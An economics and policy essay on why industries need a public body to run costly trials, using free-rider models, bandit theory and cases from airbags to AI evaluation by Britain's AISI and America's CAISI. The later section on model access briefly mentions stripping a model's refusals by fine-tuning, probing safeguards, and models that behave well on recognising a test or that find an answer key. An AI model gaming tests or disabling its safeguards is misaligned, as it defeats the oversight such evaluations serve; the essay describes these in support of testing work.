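# A publicly funded body that runs risky trials for a whole industry

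## Why firms leave a risky trial to someone else

A designated experimenter is a public or jointly funded body that runs trials for a whole industry. A trial is any test that yields information only when somebody carries it out, at some cost or danger. Examples include crashing a car, giving a new drug to patients, and switching off an AI model's filters against misuse to measure how much it would then help an attacker. Firms run many trials themselves, but some trials are expensive or could go wrong, and produce a result that every competitor can use as well as the firm that paid for it. Each firm then has a reason to wait and learn from someone else's trial, which economists call free-riding, and the trial may never happen. Governments have dealt with this problem in physics, road safety, infectious disease and medicine by giving the job to a dedicated body. Since 2023, several have also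 set up bodies to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

### A result that everyone can use

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. The result of a trial comes close to this. Once one firm has learned that a component cracks in the cold, a second firm can use the finding without taking it away from the first, and only secrecy can prevent it. The firm that ran the trial still bears the cost and the danger. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI safety, arguing that markets may provide too little of it because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits.

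A small example shows the size of the gap. Ten firms build their products around the same component, which has a hidden defect with probability 0.02. If the defect is there and nobody finds it, each firm will lose 100, in whatever unit of money. A test costs 5. If the defect exists, the test reveals it with probability 0.6, early enough for every firm to avoid the loss. To a single firm the test is worth

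0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2

and to ten firms it is worth 12. The industry would gain 7 by having the test done, yet a firm that ran it alone would expect to lose 3.8, so no firm runs it. Nobody has been careless; every firm has done its sums correctly. The 100 also covers only the firms' own losses. If the defect would injure customers who never receive compensation, the case for the test grows stronger and the firms' reckoning stays where it was.

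Ten firms could split the cost of the test, each paying 0.5 for a result worth 1.2 to it. But a firm that refuses while the other nine go ahead saves its 0.5 and still learns the result. Refusing remains profitable until only five firms are left in the group. If one of those five refused, the other four would drop the test, because it is worth 4.8 to them in total and costs 5. Five firms could therefore fund the test while the other five learn the result without paying, and every firm would prefer to be one of those that don't pay.

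The example applies less well the more the firms' products differ. Suppose the tested firm's product has the defect, and each of the other nine firms' products shares it with probability r. The test is then worth 1.2 × (1 + 9r) to the industry, which exceeds its cost once r is above about 0.35. If rivals learn nothing from one firm's result, free-riding gives no reason for a joint trial, though buyers may still want an independent one.

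A firm also can't easily run the test and sell what it finds. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic economic explanation. Buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. A warning about a particular seal, for example, is hard to advertise without giving it away. Any buyer can also copy the information at little or no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Patents help only in part, since using a finding tends to reveal it. Even if the market did work, it would restrict access to a finding that costs almost nothing to pass on and that everyone ought to have. Arrow added that firms shy away from risky projects, and concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other agency not governed by profit and loss, to finance research.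 He used "invention" broadly to mean the production of information, and one of his examples is a series of tests on the heat resistance of a metal.

An offshore oil exploration well is expensive, and its result gives rivals information about the neighbouring seabed, so firms can free-ride by waiting for others to drill. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, used drilling records from 1964 to 1990 to estimate a model of firms that choose between drilling now and waiting for a rival's result. In the estimated model, firms see the outcome of a rival's well 64% of the time. When Hodgson removed the incentive to wait from the model, exploration happened about a year and a half earlier and the industry's surplus rose by 52%.

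Secrecy would weaken the incentive to wait, but it also leads firms to drill where their rivals already know there is nothing. In Hodgson's simulations, sharing all results while holding the incentive to wait at its old level raised surplus by 24%. British rules kept well data confidential for about five years. Hodgson found that either a longer or a shorter period would have raised surplus, and that immediate publication would have raised it most, by 28%. These figures come from a model in a working paper, and they can't be checked by repeating the North Sea drilling under different rules. There is stronger evidence for the behaviour behind them. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found that models in which leaseholders act separately describe the drilling better than models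 in which they cooperate.

### When each firm would rather another went first

In the defect example, no single firm could justify the trial. Free-riding can also stop a trial that would be worthwhile for any one firm. Suppose the trial costs 1 and is worth 2 to each firm. A firm would run it if it knew nobody else would, but would save its money if it expected another firm to act. Diekmann (1985) named this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and pointed out that it has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the others do. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, illustrate it with drivers who pass a broken traffic signal. One phone call is enough, but if every driver assumes that another has called, the signal stays broken.

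The game has a stable outcome in which one named firm runs the trial and the rest do not. It has as many such outcomes as there are firms, however, and Diekmann (1993) observes that players usually cannot reach any of them without coordination, since nothing in the game picks out the volunteer. If the firms are alike and make no arrangement, what remains is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each of N firms holds back with the same probability q. For a firm to be willing to leave the matter to chance, both choices must pay it equally. Running the trial yields 2 − 1 = 1 for certain. Holding back yields 2 if at least one of the other N − 1 firms acts, which happens with probability 1 − q^(N−1). Therefore

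1 = 2 × (1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q^(N−1) = 1/2.

In general, the right-hand side is the cost divided by the value. With two firms, q is 0.5, so the chance that both hold back is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With ten firms, q is about 0.926, so the chance that all ten hold back is q^10, or about 46%.

| Number of firms | Each firm acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
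| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 37% | 17% |

So the trial becomes less likely as the number of firms that would benefit from it grows. The last column shows the opposite failure, in which several firms pay for the same answer. Each firm's expected gain is 1 however many firms there are, which is what it would get by running the trial itself and ignoring everyone else. Ten firms together expect 10. Because of the two failures, this is 9 less than the 20 − 1 = 19 they would have if somebody were certain to run the trial exactly once.

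Preventing duplicate trials is not enough to ensure that a firm runs one. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) showed that even when only one of the volunteers has to do the job, the chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group. With the numbers used here and a lottery to choose among the volunteers, that chance is about 11% for two firms and 25% for ten.

People in laboratories do better than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer, when the theory predicts they should become more common. Bergstrom and colleagues offer a reason. They let subjects give up part of a 10-dollar bonus to help a group member who had received none, and estimated that between 15% and 36% preferred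 to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost 1 dollar and the experimenters named the helper, and lowest when it cost 4 dollars and nobody would know. The 46% is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. A firm might also like the credit for a safety finding, but costly trials attract fewer volunteers, and a firm that finds a fault in its own product may not want the publicity. Repeating the trials doesn't remove the problem either. In the bandit model in Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), players who keep testing and watch one another's results still free-ride, though each also has some reason to test because it encourages the others to do so.

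### Giving the task to one body

Ten carmakers faced a problem similar to the defect example. They had fitted airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata, and some of the inflators burst and threw metal at the people in the car. The ten formed an Independent Testing Coalition. In Kelly (2015), *Testimony of David Kelly*, its project director told a committee of the US Congress that the coalition had hired the rocket company Orbital ATK to find the cause and would publish the findings. Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016) describes thirteen months of work and more than 20,000 hours of testing and analysis, on recalls that covered about 23 million inflators in the United States. A rupture required a combination of an ammonium nitrate propellant with no drying agent, years of repeated heat in the presence of moisture, and an assembly that let the moisture in.

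Besides spreading the cost, pooling brought together results from different vehicle models. Among returned inflators of one type, 188 of the 6,452 from one model failed when tested, while none of the 9,264 from another did. Anyone who had tested only inflators from the second model would have found nothing wrong. But the joint effort came late. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists find cause of Takata air bag explosions* (2016) reports that the airbags had caused at least 10 deaths and 139 injuries by the time the coalition announced its findings. Free-riding does not fully explain the delay, since Kelly testified that experts had already studied the problem for years without finding an answer.

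The coalition was a temporary body for a single defect. A designated experimenter is a standing one, there before the defect comes to light. It may be a national laboratory or agency under one government, a treaty organisation that several states own together, or a body that state and industry fund jointly. The last of these is close to the research institutes "financed by industries, the government, and private philanthropy" for which Arrow wanted a livelier role. There are precedents for all three, and some newer cases in AI:

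- CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a treaty organisation that its member states pay for together.
- The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has new cars crashed and publishes the ratings.
- Two reference laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold the last declared stocks of smallpox virus.
- Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial tested existing drugs against Covid-19, including a cheap steroid that no company had much reason to test.
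- The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models for their governments.
- Several authors have proposed a "CERN for AI", a large public AI laboratory that many countries would fund.

Assigning the task to one body means that no firm has to guess what the others will do and nobody pays twice for the same answer, so the ten firms of the volunteer's dilemma collect their 19. But it can also lose useful parallel work. Arrow argued that early in a line of research, when nobody can yet tell which approach will succeed, it is better to start many different studies and drop the weak ones later. He also cited the view of his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments tend to centralise research too much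 and to avoid risky projects. If only one body runs the trials, the whole industry misses whatever that body overlooks, and firms that trust it may cut back their own testing.

The assignment also leaves most of the practical questions open. Arrow named two, how much to spend and how to ensure that the money is well used. He thought the best anyone could hope for on the first was to judge future returns by past ones. A public body must also obtain what it will test, which the firms in the examples above already had, and it needs the staff and equipment to test it before the result is out of date. Moving the trial to a public body does not make it less dangerous, so the body needs containment, meaning barriers that keep the trial from affecting anything outside it. Its results have to change what firms do. The test in the defect example was worth 12 only on the assumption that all ten firms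 would act on the finding. If only four act, it is worth 4.8 and should not have been run. The body must stay independent of the firms it tests and of whoever pays for it, which is difficult when these are the same companies, as with the ten in the Takata coalition.

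## How much one experimenter should test for everyone

Economists can say more exactly than Arrow did how much testing is worth its cost in a single line of trials. They use "bandit" models, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A player can find out whether a machine pays well only by putting money in, and has to decide when to give up on it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) solves a simple version in which several players see the results from one another's machines. One can use the solution to calculate the stopping belief, which is the probability of success below which further testing is no longer worth its cost. The stopping belief is much lower for a body that tests on behalf of an industry than for a firm that tests for itself.

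### When to stop

In the model, every firm has a safe option and a risky one. Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities that can treat patients with an established drug or a new one. The risky option is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A good one produces successes at random times and pays more on average than the safe option, while a bad one never produces anything. A single success by any firm therefore proves that the risky option is good, and all firms switch to it permanently. A stretch without success makes everyone a little more pessimistic but doesn't prove that the option is bad. The cost of a trial is the safe payoff a firm gives up while testing.

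The safe option pays s a year. The risky option pays nothing if it is bad and an average of g a year if it is good, where g is larger than s. Each trial of a good option produces successes at a rate of λ a year, so the first success takes 1/λ years on average. Firms discount the future at a rate of r a year, which makes a permanent income of 1 a year worth 1/r today. The ratio μ = r/λ is high when firms are impatient or results come slowly. The current probability that the risky option is good is p.

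Suppose a firm on its own wonders whether to go on testing for one more day. Testing costs it s − gp per unit of time, the safe payoff minus what the risky option brings in on average. A success arrives at rate λp and raises the firm's income from s to g permanently, which is worth (g − s)/r. If the day brings no success, the firm will be slightly more pessimistic than before and will stop, so there is nothing else to count. The firm is indifferent when

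s − gp = λp(g − s)/r

and solving for p gives the stopping belief of a firm alone:

μs / (μg + g − s).

Now let N firms act as one. A trial still costs one safe payoff, but its success benefits N firms, so the right-hand side of the first equation is N times as large. The stopping belief falls to

μs / (μg + N(g − s)).

With s = 1, g = 2, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, μ is 0.5 and a good option takes an average of five years of testing to show a success. A firm alone stops testing when its belief that the option is good falls to 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25. Ten firms acting as one stop at 0.5/(1 + 10), or about 0.045. At any belief below 0.5, the risky option has a lower expected immediate payoff than the safe one, so firms that still test it do so for the information.

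Ten firms that each look after their own interests stop testing at 0.25, just as a single firm would. They stop there because the last firm to test knows that no other will take over from it and ignores the other nine firms' gains, so it faces the same choice as a firm alone. Keller and colleagues proved this for the equilibrium in which all firms behave alike and for those in which firms swap the roles of tester and free-rider a finite number of times. In these equilibria, the total amount of testing is the same whether the industry has one firm or ten.

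The amount of testing depends only on where beliefs start and stop. At belief p, the odds against the option are (1 − p)/p. If no success arrives, the number of trial-years (one trial running for one year) is the logarithm of the ratio of the final odds to the initial odds, divided by λ. The odds against are 1.5 at a starting belief of 0.40 and 3 at 0.25, so with λ = 0.2, free-riding firms run ln(2)/0.2 = 3.5 trial-years before giving up, and they miss a good option half the time. Ten firms acting as one would run 13.2 trial-years, stopping when the odds reached 21, and would miss a good option only 7% of the time.

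Free-riding also slows the testing that firms do. In the equilibrium where firms behave alike, each puts only part of its effort into the risky option once beliefs are low enough. At a belief of 0.40 in the example, two firms together run the equivalent of 0.92 of a trial. Ten firms together run only 0.51, although the efficient number for them is ten.

### One tester for ten firms

In the cooperative plan of Keller and colleagues, all ten firms test at once, but a designated experimenter might have room for only one trial. The paper doesn't cover whether it should then stop earlier or later, but the answer follows from its model. Testing should stop when the cost of a little more exceeds the chance that it succeeds times the gain to N firms. Running two trials side by side doubles both the cost and the expected gain, so the number of trials doesn't affect the comparison. One experimenter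 serving N firms should therefore stop at the same belief as the full cooperative plan, but it learns N times more slowly unless it has N times the capacity.

In the example, free-riding firms with a starting belief of 0.20 don't test, because that is below their threshold of 0.25. The designated experimenter tests until the odds against the option being good rise from 4 to 1 to 21 to 1, which takes up to ln(21/4)/0.2 = 8.3 years with one trial at a time, or 0.83 years with ten in parallel. If the option is good, the experimenter finds out with probability 1 − 4/21, about 81%, at either speed.

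But the option is good only one time in five, so the programme has a 16% chance of success. About five in six such programmes fail, even though the decision to run them was right. A funder who looked only at successes would close the body down, and one who used Arrow's method of judging future returns by past ones would need a long record to avoid the same mistake.

Testing slowly also reduces the programme's value. In units where one firm's safe income is worth 10 in total, the programme's expected net value to the industry is 10.1 with ten parallel trials and 8.3 with one trial at a time. This loss of about 18% is much smaller than the industry's loss if nobody tests at all. But the model assumes that a good option stays good forever. If firms will replace the product within five years, a result in the eighth year is worth nothing. In practice, the number of trials that can run at once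 depends on staff and equipment.

The number of firms that can use the result matters more, as the table shows for one trial at a time and a starting belief of 0.20.

| Firms that can use the result | Stopping belief | Longest time spent testing | Chance of finding a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 0.167 | 1.1 years | 20% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2.8 years | 43% |
| 5 | 0.083 | 5.1 years | 64% |
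| 10 | 0.045 | 8.3 years | 81% |

If only three firms in ten use the result, because the others have different products or ignore it, the stopping belief rises to 0.125. A body that plans for ten users but has only three will test for five and a half years too long.

The formula can also allow for firms of different sizes. It depends on the sum of the gains, so a firm that gains five times as much as a small one counts as five small firms. Even counting only its own gains, such a firm would stop at 0.083, so it would run the trial at 0.20 that ten equal firms would not. An industry with one dominant firm therefore has less need of a designated experimenter, at least for trials that the dominant firm can profit from. Patience has a similar effect, since with a discount rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, a small firm stops at 0.167 and would also test at 0.20.

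Suppose each year of testing also causes expected harm of d to people outside the industry. A public body that counts this harm has a stopping belief of μ(s + d)/(μg + N(g − s)). In the example, setting d = 1 doubles the stopping belief to 0.09. Once d exceeds 4.5, it rises above 0.25, the belief at which a firm that ignored the harm would stop. If a trial is dangerous enough, a designated experimenter acting for everyone should therefore test less than the firms would, and should perhaps keep them from testing as well.

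All these numbers depend on an estimate of the starting probability. If that estimate should have been 0.10 instead of 0.20, the right limit for one trial at a time is 4.2 years, not 8.3. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an untried technology.

### What firms do when a public body tests

A firm that can learn from public trials has less reason to run its own, an effect known as crowding out. In the model, a firm tests only if its expected income per year exceeds s + K(s − gp), where K is the number of trials that others are running. When the belief is below 0.5, each additional outside trial raises this threshold. In the example, a firm with nobody to learn from keeps testing until the belief falls to 0.25. If a public body is running one trial and will continue until the belief falls to 0.045, a firm leaves the testing to it at any belief below about 0.38. If the body is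 running ten trials, that figure rises to about 0.48.

Public testing therefore adds less than the body's records suggest. Of the 13.2 trial-years between 0.40 and 0.045, the firms would have run the first 3.5 without it. Replacing those private trials does no harm in the model, because a public trial is as informative as a private one and even a single public trial outpaces ten free-riding firms. It would do harm if a firm's own trial could have found something that the public one can't.

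The encouragement effect that Bolton and Harris described counteracts free-riding. In their model, noisy results arrive continuously and shift beliefs up and down by small amounts. A firm that keeps testing after its rivals stop may get a mildly good result, which makes them hopeful enough to start again, and the firm then learns from their trials. Keller and Rady (2015) compare the two effects in *Breakdowns*. Trials that others run today replace a firm's own, but the prospect of trials they might run later gives it a reason to test now. Free-riding is stronger in equilibrium, so firms still test too little.

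Encouragement requires that a firm's extra testing makes others more likely to test later, and that the firm can learn something from their tests. The second condition fails in the model of Keller, Rady and Cripps, because only a success could bring rivals back to testing, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. By the same reasoning, a public body might draw firms into testing by publishing a promising but uncertain result, but publishing a final answer would give them no reason to test further.

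### When the news is a failure

Many trials look for faults, so any news they produce is bad. Keller and Rady studied this case, using the example of aircraft makers that considered replacing nickel-cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350. In Keller and Rady's model, a good technology never fails and a bad one fails at random moments. Everyone grows more confident as long as there is no failure, so testing ends only when one occurs. The threshold therefore determines whether testing begins.

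Because a period without failures is encouraging news, firms test at lower probabilities of success than they would alone. To compare the two models, suppose the safe technology costs 1 a year, a bad risky one fails every five years on average at a cost of 10, and the discount rate is still 0.1. Under the formulas in *Breakdowns*, a firm alone tests if the technology has at least a 0.25 probability of being good, and ten firms acting as one test at anything above 0.045, as before. But ten free-riding firms now test down to about 0.19. At 0.20, where they did nothing in the earlier example, each now puts about half a percent of its effort into the new technology. The shortfall in testing is smaller than when the news comes from successes, but most of it remains.

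The model also assumes that every firm sees what the others do and what they find. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys what happens otherwise. In one model, partners who all benefit from the same success work harder when they cannot see one another's effort. If a partner visibly slacks, the others know that the slacking partly explains the lack of success, so they stay more hopeful and make up for it later, which rewards the one who slacked. If partners learn from failures rather than successes, they work harder when effort is visible. The case that best fits secretive companies, in which firms see what rivals do but not what they learn, remains largely unsolved. A designated experimenter that publishes its results avoids this difficulty for its own trials, but not for the firms' trials.

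### Whether firms could manage without a central body

Free-riding is not inevitable even in these models. Keller and colleagues found that firms can come close to the efficient amount of testing if they take turns testing in ever smaller amounts, so that no firm is ever the last. But only one firm tests at a time in the final stretch, so the work is too slow. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, regard this turn-taking as a quirk of models in which firms can change course at any instant. It has no counterpart in models where they can do so only at intervals.

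A result from Hörner and colleagues is more of a challenge to the case for a central body. Most of the literature assumes that firms respond only to the current belief about the risky option, not to what other firms did earlier. Hörner and colleagues drop this assumption and let firms punish one another. Every firm tests, but if one holds back, all the others stop for good. A firm thinking of skipping its own trial must then weigh the cost it would save against the loss of everyone's trials, as a central planner would. Under some conditions, the firms test exactly as much as the planner would want, and at full speed.

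The conditions are demanding. Firms must see one another's actions and react quickly. The threat must also remain credible after a good result, so each result can change beliefs only a little, as in the noisy stream of Bolton and Harris. After one conclusive success, nobody would carry out the threat, because every firm would want to adopt the risky option. In the numerical example, the best the firms can do is test at full speed until their belief falls to 0.25 and then stop. This removes the delay but doesn't change the total amount of testing, and firms with a starting belief of 0.20 still do none. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that full efficiency is possible when the informative events are failures, which is outside the main framework of Hörner and colleagues. Even then, the industry would have to be willing to give up a useful line of testing because one member had shirked.

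Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested whether people behave like this with 100 students in Sydney. The students each played six games in groups of two or three, and each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average. Each second, a player chose between a safe option that paid 10 points and a risky one. The risky option had a one-half chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds. Otherwise it paid nothing. Players could always see the choices and payoffs of everyone in their group. In half of the groups, the risky options were all good or all bad, so players could learn from each other's results. In the other half, each player's option was good or bad independently, so they could not.

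With these numbers, a player alone should stop testing at a belief of 0.23, and theory predicts free-riding at beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35. In that range, players who could learn from one another tested 51% of the time, against 78% for players who could not, and the figures were almost identical for groups of two and three. Before the first success, exactly one player was testing 63% of the time in pairs who could learn from one another, compared with 20% in pairs who could not. For groups of three, the figures were 50% and 8%. Players who could learn from one another also switched between the options much more often, as if they were taking turns. In the best equilibrium of Hörner and colleagues, all the players would have tested together and then stopped together. Hoelzemann and Klein reject the idea that the players were trying to play this equilibrium.

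The results fit the theory of free-riding less closely than these numbers suggest. Players with a common option also tested less at more hopeful beliefs, where they had no strategic reason to hold back (68% against 90% of the time in pairs). The gap between the two kinds of group was significantly different in the predicted range only for pairs. Players also didn't stop sharply where they should have. Only two of the six games gave usable data on beliefs below 0.23. At those beliefs, players with a common option still tested between a third and half of the time, and those without one tested even more. The prediction that nobody tests at 0.20 is therefore too strong for students playing for small sums. A company with a written budget might follow the prediction more closely, but the experiment can't show that. It does support the claims that people test less when they can watch others test,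 and that they don't find the best joint plan unaided, even in pairs.

### One tester and several lines of research

The model has a single risky option, so its designated experimenter only has to decide when to stop testing. A real one also has to decide what to test, and Arrow's argument for running many studies in parallel is a reason not to leave that choice to one body, which may choose the wrong option. Crowding out makes this objection stronger because fewer firms are then trying anything else.

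A single body can still test several lines. Hoelzemann and Klein cite a 1974 theorem by Gittins and Jones about choosing among independent options whose prospects change only when someone tests them. Each option has an index that depends on that option alone, and the best plan always tests the option with the highest index. If three lines look equally promising, a period without success on the first makes it less promising than the other two, so the next trial goes to one of them. A lone tester who follows the best plan therefore spreads its work across lines without being told to.

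Suppose the example had three independent lines, each good with probability 0.20, and the industry needed only one to work. The stopping belief for each line would still be 0.045. The body would spend up to 25 trial-years, or two and a half calendar years with ten trials running at once, and would have a 41% chance of finding one that works, compared with 16% for a single line.

This answers the objection only if the body judges the prospects correctly. A body that wrongly gives a line a 3% chance will never test it, so no result will correct the error. Among ten firms with different opinions, only one would have to put the chance above 25% and care enough to try. The usual reply is to let several teams inside the body choose their own lines, each with its own budget. If one team would overlook the right line half the time, three teams whose errors are independent would all overlook it one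 time in eight. Three teams with the same director, training and list of approved methods may do hardly better than one. Separate teams will also sometimes duplicate a trial, and each has less capacity for its own line, so variety makes the work slower and more expensive.

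## Access to the product or model being tested

A body that decides to run a trial first needs the product or model it wants to test, and the firm that owns it may not want it tested. The bandit models don't include this obstacle. The body can buy the product, borrow it from the maker, or use a legal power to demand it. Crash testers mostly buy what they test, while government testers of AI models have mostly borrowed. In September 2026, Britain's AISI reportedly lost access to new American models because the US government had asked their developers to hold them back.

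### Buying, borrowing and demanding

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gets the cars for its ratings from dealers, much as a customer would. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, does the same, as does the European rating programme Euro NCAP when a model is already on sale. The maker doesn't have to agree, or even know, and it can't build a stronger car for the test because the tester takes one from the stock sold to the public. When Euro NCAP rates a car before its launch, it depends on the maker to supply the car, but Euro NCAP chooses which one to take from the production line.

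A tester who buys a car has the whole product and can drive it, cut it open or crash it, but the manufacturer can still cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference in 2013 by driving ordinary cars on the road with instruments on board, which they could do without Volkswagen's help. The RECOVERY trial could likewise test a cheap steroid without the maker's help, because hospitals already stocked it. Researchers who want to test an unlicensed drug have to ask the maker for it.

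An unreleased AI model is more like the unlicensed drug. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are stored on machines that the developer controls. Some models never go on general sale. Even after a model is released, most customers don't get the weights. They send queries over the internet and receive answers, so the developer can see who is asking, close an account or change the model the following week.

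Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are an exception. A tester can get the entire model without permission, but only once it is available to everyone. If the test then shows that the model would help people make weapons, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a carmaker that learns of a fault after launch can still repair the cars it has sold.

A public body that wants to test a model before release has to borrow it or have the power to demand it. If it borrows the model, the developer decides which models to lend, in what form and for how long. A law can settle some of these terms in advance, but its drafters have to know what kind of access to ask for.

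### How much of the model a tester gets

Access to a model can mean anything from a customer's account to a full copy with the records of how the developer made it.

| What the tester has | What it can find out | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a customer could get the model to do | Rare behaviour, and abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
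| Internal reasoning | How the model reached an answer, and whether it recognised a test | Whatever the written reasoning leaves out |
| Weights | What further training could bring out, and what happens inside the model | How the model came to be that way |
| Training information | Whether the model had seen the test questions, and what the developer rewarded | Behaviour that the developer never recorded |

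A tester can use ordinary queries to prove that a model does something dangerous, but not to prove that it never will. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 queries, a tester needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A service that answers a million queries a day would produce it about 100 times daily. A tester with a small allowance of queries, or only a few days of access, will probably miss it.

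Refusals also make testing harder. When a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the tester can't tell whether it would be able to. Testing with the safeguards off can settle this. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks with its filters disabled and 5 with them on. A tester who saw only the second result would underestimate what an attacker could do after defeating the filters. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers supply CAISI with versions with reduced safeguards for its tests.

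Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide it from customers or show them only a summary. A tester who can read it may learn that a model behaved well because it had recognised a test, or that it got a problem right by finding the answer key. But the written reasoning isn't a complete record of the computation, and it can omit what determined the answer.

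A tester who has the weights can train the model further. A small set of examples is often enough to remove a model's refusals, which shows what someone could do with a stolen or published copy. The tester can also calculate which changes to a query would most weaken the safeguards, whereas a tester with ordinary access has to guess. Having the weights also makes it possible to study the activity inside the model for signs of deception, though researchers can't yet interpret that activity reliably. A tester who holds a copy can do all this unobserved, but must protect the copy from theft by criminals and foreign governments. Some developers may prefer to keep the weights and let the tester send instructions to their machines, which lowers the risk of theft but lets the developer watch the test.

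Training information includes the data, the training methods and the developer's own test results. A tester can use it to check whether the model was trained on the test questions, in which case a high score means little, and to see what problems the developer has already found. Developers guard this information closely because rivals could copy the methods. A developer may still share parts of it while withholding the weights, so a tester doesn't have to get each level of access in order.

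A government agency testing whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon can't type questions that could reveal government secrets into a company's ordinary servers. CAISI's agreements therefore allow tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder.

### Britain's loans and their interruption

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and developers have given it access to models before release under voluntary agreements. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Giving it that power would require new legislation.

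In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only, and did not give AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, and that similar American organisations had access. A government spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release a week earlier.

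Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. Bloomberg reported that AISI had received no explanation.

A broader dispute became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed American official told Politico that the government wanted to be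 sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it had applied this policy to every new frontier model. This seems inconsistent with AISI's test of Astra before release, unless the United States had already finished its own review of the model or had made an exception for it.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, by the reporter Ross Kelly (2026), linked the request to models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. AISI could presumably still query the released versions like any other customer, but it would have lost the forms of access that customers don't get and the chance to find a fault before the public did.

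The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not among the companies in the reported request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 began earlier, at that model's launch. British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

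The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to Bloomberg's account in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan himself credited a summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

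### American testing by agreement, and the bills to require it

CAISI also depends on agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST first reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover other frontier developers or provide for any public account of the tests. CAISI later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

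On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second channel and gave most of the work to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the scheme. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others. The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The definition rests on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology.

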